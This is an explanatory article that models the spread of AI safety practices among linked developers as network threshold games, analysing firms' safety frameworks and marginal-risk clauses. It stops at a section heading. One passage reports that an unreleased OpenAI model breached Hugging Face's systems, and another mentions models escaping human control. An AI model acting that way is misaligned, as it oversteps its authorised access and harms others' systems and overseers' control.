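# Will a Safety Practice Spread Among Linked AI Developers? Convergence and Computation in Network Adoption Games

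## The adoption game: developers, links and stable states

When some developers of advanced AI adopt a safety measure, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release, the others have to decide whether to adopt it too, and each decision may depend on what that developer's rivals and partners do. The others may follow, the first adopters may drop the measure because they are alone, or the developers may keep switching back and forth indefinitely. An *adoption game* is a simple mathematical model for telling these outcomes apart. It treats developers as points in a network, each choosing whether to adopt the measure. A developer's gain from adopting depends on how many of its neighbours in the network have also adopted.

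In the last months of 2026, AI developers made a series of commitments to outside testing. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Then Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked every frontier company to follow. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). By early December, these six companies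 had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but with no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had signed its first agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz judged to fall short of Altman's promise. Outside testing may be spreading intact, or it may be becoming weaker as it spreads. To tell which, an analyst has to specify what each company is responding to.

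### The parts of the model

Each developer either adopts the measure (written 1) or does not (written 0). A *link* joins two developers, called *neighbours*, whose choices affect each other's gain. In the basic model, links run both ways and all count equally. A link can represent different relationships. For example, two companies may compete for the same customers, or one may be able to reuse the other's testing methods.

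The gain to a developer depends on its own choice, *s*, and on the number of its neighbours that adopt, *k*. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, write the benefit as *u*(*s*, *k*) and the cost of adopting as *c*. The developer does best to adopt when

*u*(1, *k*) − *u*(0, *k*) > *c*

and does best not to adopt when the difference is smaller than *c*. They rule out exact ties, so that every *k* has a single best choice. Writing down the best choice for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a row of zeros and ones, the developer's *response pattern*. A developer with four neighbours needs five entries, and one with two neighbours needs three.

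A developer's pattern can be calculated from its payoffs, using a rule from *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006). Suppose that a developer gains 2 for every neighbour that also adopts and loses 3 by adopting, while a developer that does not adopt gets 0. Adoption is then worth −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 as the number of adopting neighbours rises from zero to four. The developer therefore adopts only when at least two neighbours do, which gives the pattern 0 0 1 1 1. Real companies do not publish such numbers, so their patterns have to be inferred from other evidence, such as the conditions in their safety frameworks.

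An *increasing pattern* changes at most once, and only from 0 to 1, as in 0 0 1 1 1. Economists call this strategic complements. A developer with such a pattern is a *follower*, and its *threshold* is the number of adopting neighbours at which its best choice changes, which is two in this example. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) distinguishes absolute thresholds, which are the same number for every player, from fractional ones, which are the same share of each player's links. The distinction matters when developers have different numbers of neighbours. For example, a threshold of one half means two adopters for a company with four neighbours and one for a company with two.

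A *decreasing pattern* changes at most once, from 1 to 0. With 1 1 0 0 0, a developer adopts if at most one neighbour does, and otherwise relies on the others. Adoption decisions are then strategic substitutes, and the developer is a *free-rider*. A *non-monotone pattern* changes in both directions, as 1 0 1 0 0 does. Such patterns could plausibly come from a joint effort that is pointless if too few contribute and redundant if too many do, as Gilboa (2023) suggests in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*. This would produce something like 0 0 1 1 0.

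The last type is the *fixed developer*, which makes the same choice whatever its neighbours do. If most developers are fixed, the model is of little use. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, borrows Max Weber's example of people who put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, mostly in response to the rain and hardly at all in response to one another. The White House dates raise the same doubt. If six companies hire auditors in the same month because the administration asked all of them, they may appear to be following one another when they are not.

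A response pattern depends only on the *number* of adopting neighbours, not on which ones they are. Without this restriction, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose three developers are all linked, but each responds to one particular rival: the first adopts exactly when the third does not, the second exactly when the first does not, and the third exactly when the second does not. If the first adopts, the second stays out, so the third adopts, and then the first should not have adopted. Starting with the first staying out leads to the same kind of contradiction. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proved that any network containing a closed loop with an odd number of links, such as a triangle, admits a game of substitutes with no stable outcome. When developers respond only to the count, and links are two-way and equal, decreasing patterns always have a stable outcome,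 as Klimm and Stahlberg showed in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs* (2023). An analyst who suspects that a company watches one rival and ignores the rest should therefore not rely on results about counts.

A *state* records which developers adopt and which do not. In a *stable state*, which game theorists call a pure Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. This means that every developer's choice matches the entry in its pattern for the number of its neighbours that adopt.

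*Best-response dynamics* describe how a network might reach a stable state. One developer at a time looks at its neighbours and switches if its present choice is not its best one. The process stops only at a stable state, where no developer wants to switch.

### A network of six developers

In a small network that illustrates the definitions, three large developers, P, Q and R, are all linked to one another. Three small developers are each linked to two of the large ones: X to P and Q, Y to Q and R, and Z to R and P. The network has nine links, three among the large developers and six between large and small. P, Q and R have four neighbours each, and X, Y and Z have two. The network is invented and does not represent the six signatories of the accord.

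Suppose all six developers are followers with a threshold of two. The large ones have the pattern 0 0 1 1 1, and only the first three entries, 0 0 1, matter for the small ones. Suppose also that the three large developers have adopted and the small ones have not. This state is stable if what each developer is doing matches the entry in its pattern for its number of adopting neighbours.

| Developer | Neighbours | Choice now | Adopting neighbours | Best choice | Wants to switch? |
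|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, X, Z | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Q | P, R, X, Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| R | P, Q, Y, Z | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| X | P, Q | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Y | Q, R | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Z | R, P | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |

A single "yes" makes a state unstable, and this state has three. If X, Y and Z switch in turn, the large developers end up with four adopting neighbours each and the small ones with two. No developer then wants to switch, so universal adoption is stable. The state in which nobody adopts is also stable, because every count is zero and every pattern begins with 0. Of the 64 possible states, only these two are stable.

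Now suppose only P and Q have adopted. R and X each see two adopters and want to join. P and Q each see one, which is below their threshold, and want to leave. If R moves first, P and Q each see two adopters, which is enough for them to stay, and the measure spreads to all six developers. If P moves first, Q is the only adopter left and drops out too, so nobody keeps the measure. The developers, links and patterns are identical in the two cases, so a forecast from this starting point needs evidence about who is likely to move first.

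### Existence, convergence and computation

Three questions about a network like this one are easy to confuse: whether a stable state exists, whether the developers will reach one through their own switching, and whether an analyst can compute one quickly.

A stable state can exist without the developers ever reaching it. For example, two linked developers might each want to adopt only if the other does not. There are two stable states, with one adopter in each. If neither has adopted at the start and both revise their choices at the same moment, both adopt. At the next revision both drop out, and the cycle repeats forever. If they move one at a time, the first adopts, the second has no reason to, and the process stops after one switch. A description of the dynamics should therefore include the order and timing of moves. The standard assumption is that one developer moves at a time.

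Knowing that a stable state exists does not mean it can be found quickly. Klimm and Stahlberg studied networks of free-riders whose links differ in strength. These networks always have a stable state, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A method counts as quick if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network. Checking every state is not quick in this sense. Six developers have 2⁶ = 64 states, but sixty have 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion.

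How much this matters depends on the size of the network. For the handful of companies that build the most capable models, a computer can check every state, so the hardness theorems are not a practical obstacle. They become one when the network also includes the many smaller developers, suppliers and deployers around those companies. Even for small networks, the theorems give some reason to doubt that any simple rule of thumb will distinguish networks that settle from those that cannot.

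The central term in these theorems is *NP-complete*. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if anyone given a proposed solution can check it quickly. Whether a network has a stable state is such a question because, as Gilboa points out, one can check a proposed state by seeing whether each developer is making its best choice, as the table above does. Finding a stable state can be much harder. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for every question in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Gilboa showed that for every non-monotone pattern that eventually stays at 0, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of developers who share the pattern has a stable state with at least one adopter. This result concerns the worst case, and the question is easy for many particular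 networks.

### Origins of the model

The idea of a threshold comes from sociology. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins because one person has, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot stops at one rioter. In the basic version, everyone watches everyone else, and each person's net benefit from joining may cross zero only once. Granovetter warned that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if it crosses twice. In economics, Bramoullé and Kranton's *Public goods in networks* (2007) studied explicit networks in which one player's contribution can replace a neighbour's. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some players contribute and others free-ride, and that a new link gives access to more of the good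 but weakens the incentive to provide it. Galeotti and colleagues (circulated from 2006, published in 2010) covered both complements and substitutes in one framework. They stressed that even simple networks can have multiple equilibria. In a star where each player needs only one adopting neighbour, either the centre adopts alone or everyone except the centre adopts. To address this, they assumed that players know how many links they have but not the whole network. Gilboa and Nisan kept the network fully known and reduced the game to its binary form, with the same response pattern for every player. Klimm and Stahlberg allowed each player a different pattern, and the adoption game uses their version.

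### Stable does not mean safe

A stable state, in which no developer would gain by changing its choice alone, can still be worse for every developer than another state. With the payoffs used above (2 for each adopting neighbour, minus a cost of 3), each large developer gains 5 and each small one gains 1 if all adopt, while all of them get 0 if none do. But a developer that adopted alone would lose 3, so nobody starts. On any network where every pattern begins with 0, the state in which nobody adopts is stable, however valuable the measure would be. Gilboa and Nisan call this equilibrium trivial and ask whether there is one with at least one adopter, which is also the more useful question for someone who cares about safety.

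Granovetter illustrated this with the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most did not think it right to break the law, or even particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status, so they joined in. No one could have told from their thresholds alone that the outcome suited hardly any of them. For AI developers, the model also leaves out what the public gains or loses, because the payoffs are the companies' own. Nor does a 1 distinguish a thorough outside test from a thin one. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors count as adoption if the measure is "some outside evaluation", but on Mowshowitz's reading they do not if the measure is evaluation with an employee's access.

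## Working out how each developer responds to its neighbours

An analyst can work out a developer's response pattern by calculating it from estimated gains and costs, or by taking it from the developer's published rules. The calculation mainly shows which assumptions lead to which pattern. Published rules are better evidence about a particular company, but they usually determine only some of the entries in its pattern.

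### From gains to patterns

Let *g*(*k*) = *u*(1, *k*) − *u*(0, *k*) − *c* be a developer's net gain from adopting when *k* of its neighbours adopt. The developer adopts when *g*(*k*) is positive. Since only the sign matters, multiplying all the gains and costs by the same positive number doesn't change its decision. The payoffs in the earlier example, 2*k* − 3, therefore give the same pattern as *k* − 1.5 in the table below for a developer with four neighbours.

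| Net gain *g*(*k*) | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | Pattern | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* − 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 0 1 1 1 | increasing |
| 0.5 − *k* | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 1 0 0 0 0 | decreasing |
| −1.4 + 2*k* − 0.5*k*² | −1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0 1 1 1 0 | non-monotone |

The formula *k* − 1.5 can describe a measure that puts its adopter at a disadvantage against rivals that do not adopt it. Suppose the measure is worth 2.5 to the developer after its direct costs, and each neighbour that does not adopt reduces that value by 1, for example by releasing its models sooner and winning customers. With four neighbours, 4 − *k* of them do not adopt, so the net gain is 2.5 − (4 − *k*), which is *k* − 1.5. The developer therefore gains from adopting only if at most two neighbours do not adopt.

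When *g*(*k*) = 0.5 − *k*, a developer benefits from its neighbours' safety work. Adopting alone is worth 0.5, and each neighbour that adopts lowers the value of doing the same work by 1, because the developer can use that neighbour's results. It therefore drops out as soon as one neighbour adopts. A negative *g*(*k*) means that the developer has no reason to add work of its own, though it may be better off than when it worked alone if all four neighbours share their results.

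In the last formula, 2*k* is the pull to follow, which grows steadily, and −0.5*k*² is the spillover, which starts small and grows at an increasing rate. When *k* neighbours have already adopted, one more changes the net gain by 1.5 − *k*. The first two adopters therefore make adoption more attractive, by 1.5 and 0.5, and the next two make it less attractive, by 0.5 and 1.5.

A gain that rises and then falls gives a non-monotone pattern only if it crosses zero twice. If the constant is 0.1 instead of −1.4, the developer always adopts, and if it is −2.1, the developer never adopts. Even a small change, from −1.4 to −1.6, turns the pattern 0 1 1 1 0 into 0 0 1 0 0. Nobody could estimate a real company's gains that precisely, so an analyst should rely more on whether the gain rises or falls than on exact thresholds.

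A developer's pattern also depends on how many neighbours it has. If every company in the six-developer network had the gain −1.4 + 2*k* − 0.5*k*², the large developers P, Q and R would have the non-monotone pattern 0 1 1 1 0. The small developers X, Y and Z have only two neighbours each, so their pattern would stop at 0 1 1, which would make them followers. The number of neighbours also matters in the story about corner-cutting rivals. A developer with two neighbours loses at most 2 to them, so its net gain is 2.5 − (2 − *k*), or *k* + 0.5, and it always adopts. If the gain depended instead on how many neighbours *adopt*, it would be *k* − 1.5 for every developer. P, Q and R would respond as before, but X, Y and Z would have the pattern 0 0 1.

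### Which measures fit which force

Deciding which force dominates for a given safety measure is mostly a matter of judgment, and the assignments here are illustrations. Measures that delay a release or use up computing power, such as monitoring, plausibly fit the increasing pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power used by the company's new monitoring during training and testing at roughly 20% of what is needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

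Protecting model weights from theft may also fit an increasing pattern, for a different reason. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. Strong security at one company therefore prevents less harm when its neighbours are careless, even though it costs the company the same amount.

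Free-riding is more likely when others can copy the safety work, such as published tests for dangerous capabilities or a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A scheme for sharing accident reports might combine both forces. A lone member has nobody to learn from, but once most developers belong, an outsider may learn almost as much from what they publish as it would by joining.

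Many real measures combine several of these patterns. Outside testing before release delays a product, which favours following, but it also produces test methods that other companies can reuse, which favours free-riding. An analyst may do better to treat the delay and the test methods as separate measures, each with its own pattern.

Events at a single company can also shift its whole pattern of responses. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It gave as reasons that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that there was preliminary evidence that another, called Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Neither reason concerns a rival's safeguards,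 so in the model such an event adds the same amount to *g*(*k*) for every *k*. If it adds 2 to *k* − 1.5, the result is *k* + 0.5, and the follower becomes a fixed adopter for as long as the effect lasts.

### What companies' own rules imply

Many AI companies have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Some frameworks include a *marginal-risk clause*, which allows the company to lower its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as the company's own previous model, whereas absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looks at companies that use their competitors'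 models as the baseline. It counts thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025, at least six of which referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The six references vary widely in strength. Amazon considers only whether a model gives "uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools, which might include other companies' models. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold, although Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

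OpenAI has the most explicit conditions. Its first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, but the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does. The clause applies when another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in some dangerous area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the situation and judging that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) left out most of these conditions when it described the new policy as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium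 risk".

Suppose OpenAI had four rivals with comparable models. If all four had comparable safeguards, the clause would not apply, and OpenAI would keep its own. One rival without such safeguards would trigger it. If OpenAI then always lowered its safeguards, its pattern would be 0 0 0 0 1, an increasing pattern with the highest possible threshold. But OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust, so each of the first four entries could be 0 or 1. They also depend on how the analyst defines the measure. Safeguards that are weaker than before but still better than the rival's count as 0 if the measure is "the original level of safeguards", and as 1 if it is "better safeguards than the weakest rival".

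This clause may change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards. The April 2025 wording therefore appears to be the latest published version of the clause, but an analyst should check that it is still current before relying on it.

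Google DeepMind's wording has become less openly conditional. Its first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its own use of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, which is close to the definition of a follower. Williams and colleagues report that the company removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision for adjusting its security levels when comparable public models have weaker security.

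Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps this provision. It also lists other public models as a factor in deciding whether Google can release a model that people might misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The corresponding list for models that might automate AI research or undermine human control omits this factor, although Google does compare itself with others on the security of such models. For a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI research teams, Google recommends very strong security but adds that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt it. This suggests that Google gains more from adopting when more rivals adopt, at least for security and protection against misuse. It does not give a threshold, because rivals' safeguards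 are only one of several factors.

Anthropic has changed its rule the most. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It did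 not weaken the safeguards it already had. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the old policy defaulted to 1 and the new one makes no commitment either way.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Some of its commitments apply whatever other companies do. One is to maintain or improve Anthropic's existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic is a fixed developer for that measure.

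An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios where Anthropic's commitments do depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that plausibly explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying as needed.

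The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", is not limited to such models. When a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. One such competitor is enough to prompt this effort, so if the effort succeeds, the response pattern is 0 1 1 1 1. Anthropic is therefore a fixed developer for one measure, has a threshold of one for another, and will delay a highly capable model only under much stricter conditions. Because the response pattern depends on both the company and the measure, an analyst should not label a company a follower in general.

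### The argument for conditional safeguards

Anthropic justifies its conditional commitments with a collective-action argument. It says that the total risk depends on all developers, and that if one paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Anthropic, this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI similarly justifies its clause by saying that a rival's unprotected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. Google likewise says that some measures help society only if all relevant companies provide similar protection.

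Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive and suspect a second motive that none of the frameworks states, which is that strict safeguards may put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Both explanations lead to the same increasing pattern but suggest different remedies. If companies lower their safeguards because they think these no longer do much good, evidence that the safeguards still prevent harm should change their minds. If companies do so to avoid losing business, such evidence will not help much, and a rule that binds every competitor would work better. However, a reputation for safety can also bring a company customers and talented staff. If this benefit comes from standing out, it is largest when few others have adopted, which pushes towards a decreasing pattern.

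The main objection in the GovAI brief is that a developer who lowers its safeguards to a rival's level leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that often fail. For example, if a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, a second unprotected model adds no risk if the terrorist already knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination.

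For other kinds of harm, the argument for lowering safeguards is weaker still. More people receive bad medical advice as more people use unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the risk. This may be why, for misuse but not for loss of control, Google's framework compares deployment safeguards with those of other public models, though Google does not give a reason.

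In terms of *g*(*k*), these objections mean that a company's safeguards do less good when a rival has none, but still do some good. A company that applied OpenAI's conditions strictly would then seldom be allowed to lower its safeguards, because doing so would usually increase the overall risk. However, the company itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it has limited information about its rivals and a commercial interest in the answer. Williams and colleagues argue from how the risks work and give no example of a company that has used its clause.

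They also argue that such clauses could erode standards even if every assessment were correct. The least responsible company could set the baseline for the whole industry, because one defector may be enough for all the others to lower their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its own safeguards could fall, but does not stop them from falling. The erosion could also be gradual, with each company accepting small increases in risk and nobody noticing the total. Ten decisions that each raised total risk by 2% would together raise it by about 22%. A game in which each developer either adopts a measure or does not can represent this gradual erosion only if the analyst divides the measure into several levels and gives each level its own pattern.

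Written rules can spread from company to company. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that others will treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own framework as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the transparency measures that came with it. They still came to see the rewrite more favourably, partly because they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a commitment the company would not keep.

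The threshold for joining may also differ from the threshold for leaving. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The GovAI brief adds that a company which first recognises a risk and later weakens its protection may find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. These burdens fall on a company that lowers its safeguards, but not on one that never had them. Suppose they reduce the payoff from leaving by 1 for the developer with gain *k* − 1.5. Its gain from staying is then *k* − 0.5, so it joins only when at least two neighbours have adopted but stays as long as at least one has. The basic model allows only one response pattern per developer, so an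 analyst should use the pattern for leaving when the question is whether existing safeguards will survive.

### Choosing what to count

Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model is monotone, though it can look non-monotone. Here, a rival is *close* if it has a highly capable model or soon will, and *protected* if it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Assuming Anthropic has good evidence about whether its rivals are close and protected, its first two scenarios work out as follows.

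| Close rivals, protected | Close rivals, unprotected | Does Anthropic commit to delay if needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 4 | no commitment |
| 2 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | no commitment |
| 4 | 0 | yes |

An analyst might order the cases by the number of protected rivals. In the first case, no rival is close, and Anthropic commits to delay. In the next three cases, some close rivals are protected and others are not, and Anthropic makes no commitment. In the last case, all four rivals are close and protected, and Anthropic again commits to delay. With 1 for "commitment" and 0 for "no commitment", the row is 1 0 0 0 1, which falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1.

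But the number of protected rivals does not determine what Anthropic has committed to. With two protected rivals, its commitment depends on whether it also has unprotected ones. With no protected rivals, its commitment depends on whether it has a clear lead or faces four unprotected rivals. The apparent reversal arises because both the number of close rivals and their safeguards change along the row.

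Anthropic's commitment depends consistently on the number of *unprotected* close rivals. If there are none, Anthropic commits to delay as needed, and if there are one or more, it makes no commitment. The two scenarios amount to a single condition, that no close rival is unprotected, which is automatically true when no rival is close. The commitment is monotone in the number of unprotected close rivals because it changes only once as that number grows.

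The entries in the row 1 0 0 0 0 are ordered by the number of close rivals that have *not* adopted, whereas the usual order counts those that have. With four close rivals, zero unprotected means four protected, so in the usual order the row is 0 0 0 0 1, and Anthropic would be a follower that adopts only once all four rivals have. Reading the original row as if it were in the usual order would make Anthropic look like a free-rider. This mistake matters because the difficult cases in the theory are the non-monotone ones, and an analyst who made it might conclude that the network was hard to analyse when it was not.

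Both rows also wrongly treat the lack of a commitment as a decision not to delay. Anthropic states that its commitments do not preclude caution in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases they do not cover. It added the point about pausing in April 2026. The entries without a commitment should therefore be blank. The row, ordered by the number of unprotected rivals, is then 1 – – – –, and the four blanks can be filled in 16 ways. Five of them give a monotone pattern, including 1 1 1 1 1, in which Anthropic delays whatever its rivals do. The other eleven would require Anthropic to stop delaying at some number of unprotected rivals and start again at a higher number. That seems unlikely given its reasoning about competition, but the policy does not rule it out.

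### A checklist for classifying a pattern

1. Define the measure precisely enough for a yes-or-no answer, including its level. "Outside testers with an employee's access" is better than "outside testing". If one part of the measure favours following and another favours free-riding, treat them separately.
2. List the neighbours. A company that is far behind may not be one yet.
3. Choose what to count, and look for two situations with the same count but different responses. If there are any, try another count. If no count works, the developer is probably responding to particular rivals, and results about counts do not apply to it.
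4. Write down an entry for every possible number of adopting neighbours, from zero to all of them. Use the sign of *g*(*k*) or a published rule, and check that the rule is still in force.
5. Enter a 1 where the company has committed to adopt and a 0 where it has committed not to. Leave a blank where it has only permitted itself to do something, or has said nothing.
6. Fill the blanks in every plausible way, and vary any uncertain gains and costs. If the type of pattern changes, carry each version through the rest of the analysis.
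7. If the developer has already adopted, work out the row again with the costs of dropping the measure included.
8. Read the finished row from left to right, and classify the developer by how often the row changes and in which direction.

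## When adopting neighbours make adoption more attractive

Suppose every response pattern in a network is increasing, so that no developer reacts to more adoption by dropping out. This includes fixed developers, since one that always adopts has a threshold of zero and one that never adopts has a threshold higher than its number of neighbours. Such a network always has a stable state, and an analyst can find one by hand. Often there are several, and it is harder to predict which one the developers will end up in.

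### The smallest and largest stable states

Suppose that nobody has adopted at first, and that developers who want to adopt do so one at a time until no others want to join. No adopter ever wants to leave during this process, because it joined when the number of its adopting neighbours had reached its threshold, and that number has not fallen since. Each of the *n* developers therefore switches at most once, so the process reaches a stable state after at most *n* switches.

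This is the smallest stable state, meaning that everyone who adopts in it also adopts in every other stable state. Suppose some stable state S leaves out at least one developer that joined, and let D be the first such developer to join. Everyone who joined before D adopts in S, so D has at least as many adopting neighbours in S as it had when it joined. D would then want to adopt in S, which contradicts the stability of S. The argument works for any order of joining, so every order leads to the same state.

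If all developers start as adopters and can then drop the practice, the network reaches the largest stable state, again in at most *n* switches, by the same argument in reverse. Developers in the smallest stable state adopt in every stable state, and those outside the largest adopt in none. For the rest, the outcome depends on where the network starts and the order in which developers move. If both runs end in the same state, it is the only stable one.

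The two runs are especially useful when there are too many stable states to list. Twelve developers in six separate linked pairs, each with a threshold of one, have 2⁶ = 64 stable states, because in each pair either both developers adopt or neither does. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues showed in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019) that a network of *n* developers who are all linked to one another has far fewer, at most *n* + 1, however much their thresholds differ.

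The proofs require only that one more adopter never makes adoption less attractive. They therefore also hold when some links are one-way, so that a developer counts only the adopters it watches. They hold too when links differ in strength and a developer adds up the weights of its links to adopters. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) proved the result in this general form in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*.

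### Starting with some adopters

If some developers have already adopted, joining and leaving can alternate, and the simple count of *n* switches no longer applies. On a two-way network with equal links, the switching must still end. The proof uses a *potential*, a single number for the whole network that falls with every switch:

potential = sum of (threshold − ½) over all adopters − number of links between adopters

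When a developer with threshold *t* joins while *j* of its neighbours adopt, the potential changes by *t* − ½ − *j*. The developer joins only if *j* is at least *t*, so the potential falls by at least ½. When the developer leaves, the potential changes by *j* − *t* + ½. It leaves only if *j* is at most *t* − 1, so the potential again falls by at least ½. With *n* developers and *m* links, the potential lies between −(*m* + *n*/2) and *m* + *n*/2, so developers can switch at most 4*m* + 2*n* times in total.

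In the six-developer network with a threshold of two, each adopter adds 1.5 to the potential and each link between adopters subtracts 1. If only P and Q have adopted, the potential is 3 − 1 = 2. The table shows the potential along the two paths from the earlier example.

| Switch | If R moves first | Potential | If P moves first | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P and Q adopt | 2 | P and Q adopt | 2 |
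| 1 | R joins | 1.5 | P leaves | 1.5 |
| 2 | X joins | 1 | Q leaves | 0 |
| 3 | Y joins | 0.5 | | |
| 4 | Z joins | 0 | | |

Both paths end at zero, the lowest value the potential can take in this network. The potential guarantees that the developers will settle, but here it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2022) approaches this problem by assuming that players are uncertain about their environment. Its algorithm then divides the network into communities whose members all have the same propensity to adopt.

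The potential argument requires two-way links, because it counts each link between two adopters once but needs that link to matter to both. On a one-way network, an unlucky order of moves can keep developers switching forever. Suppose B watches A, C watches B and A watches C, each with a threshold of one, and only A has adopted. B adopts because A has, and then A drops the practice because C has not adopted. B is now the only adopter, and repeating this pair of moves around the network makes C the only adopter, then A again.

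Arditti and colleagues proved that a random order of moves breaks such cycles with probability one. From any state, the network reaches a stable state in at most 2*n* switches if every developer that wants to join does so, and then every developer that wants to leave does so. A random order will eventually produce such a sequence.

This assumes that thresholds stay the same. Arditti and colleagues also studied outside pressure that changes over time. In one of their examples, only one of seven players is under pressure. If the pressure is always too weak to override that player's neighbours, the network settles with everybody adopting or nobody adopting. If the pressure can force the player first one way and then the other, it can make the whole network swing between full adoption and none forever. A developer whose attitude depends on the latest accident or election could have a similar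 effect.

### The *k*-core test

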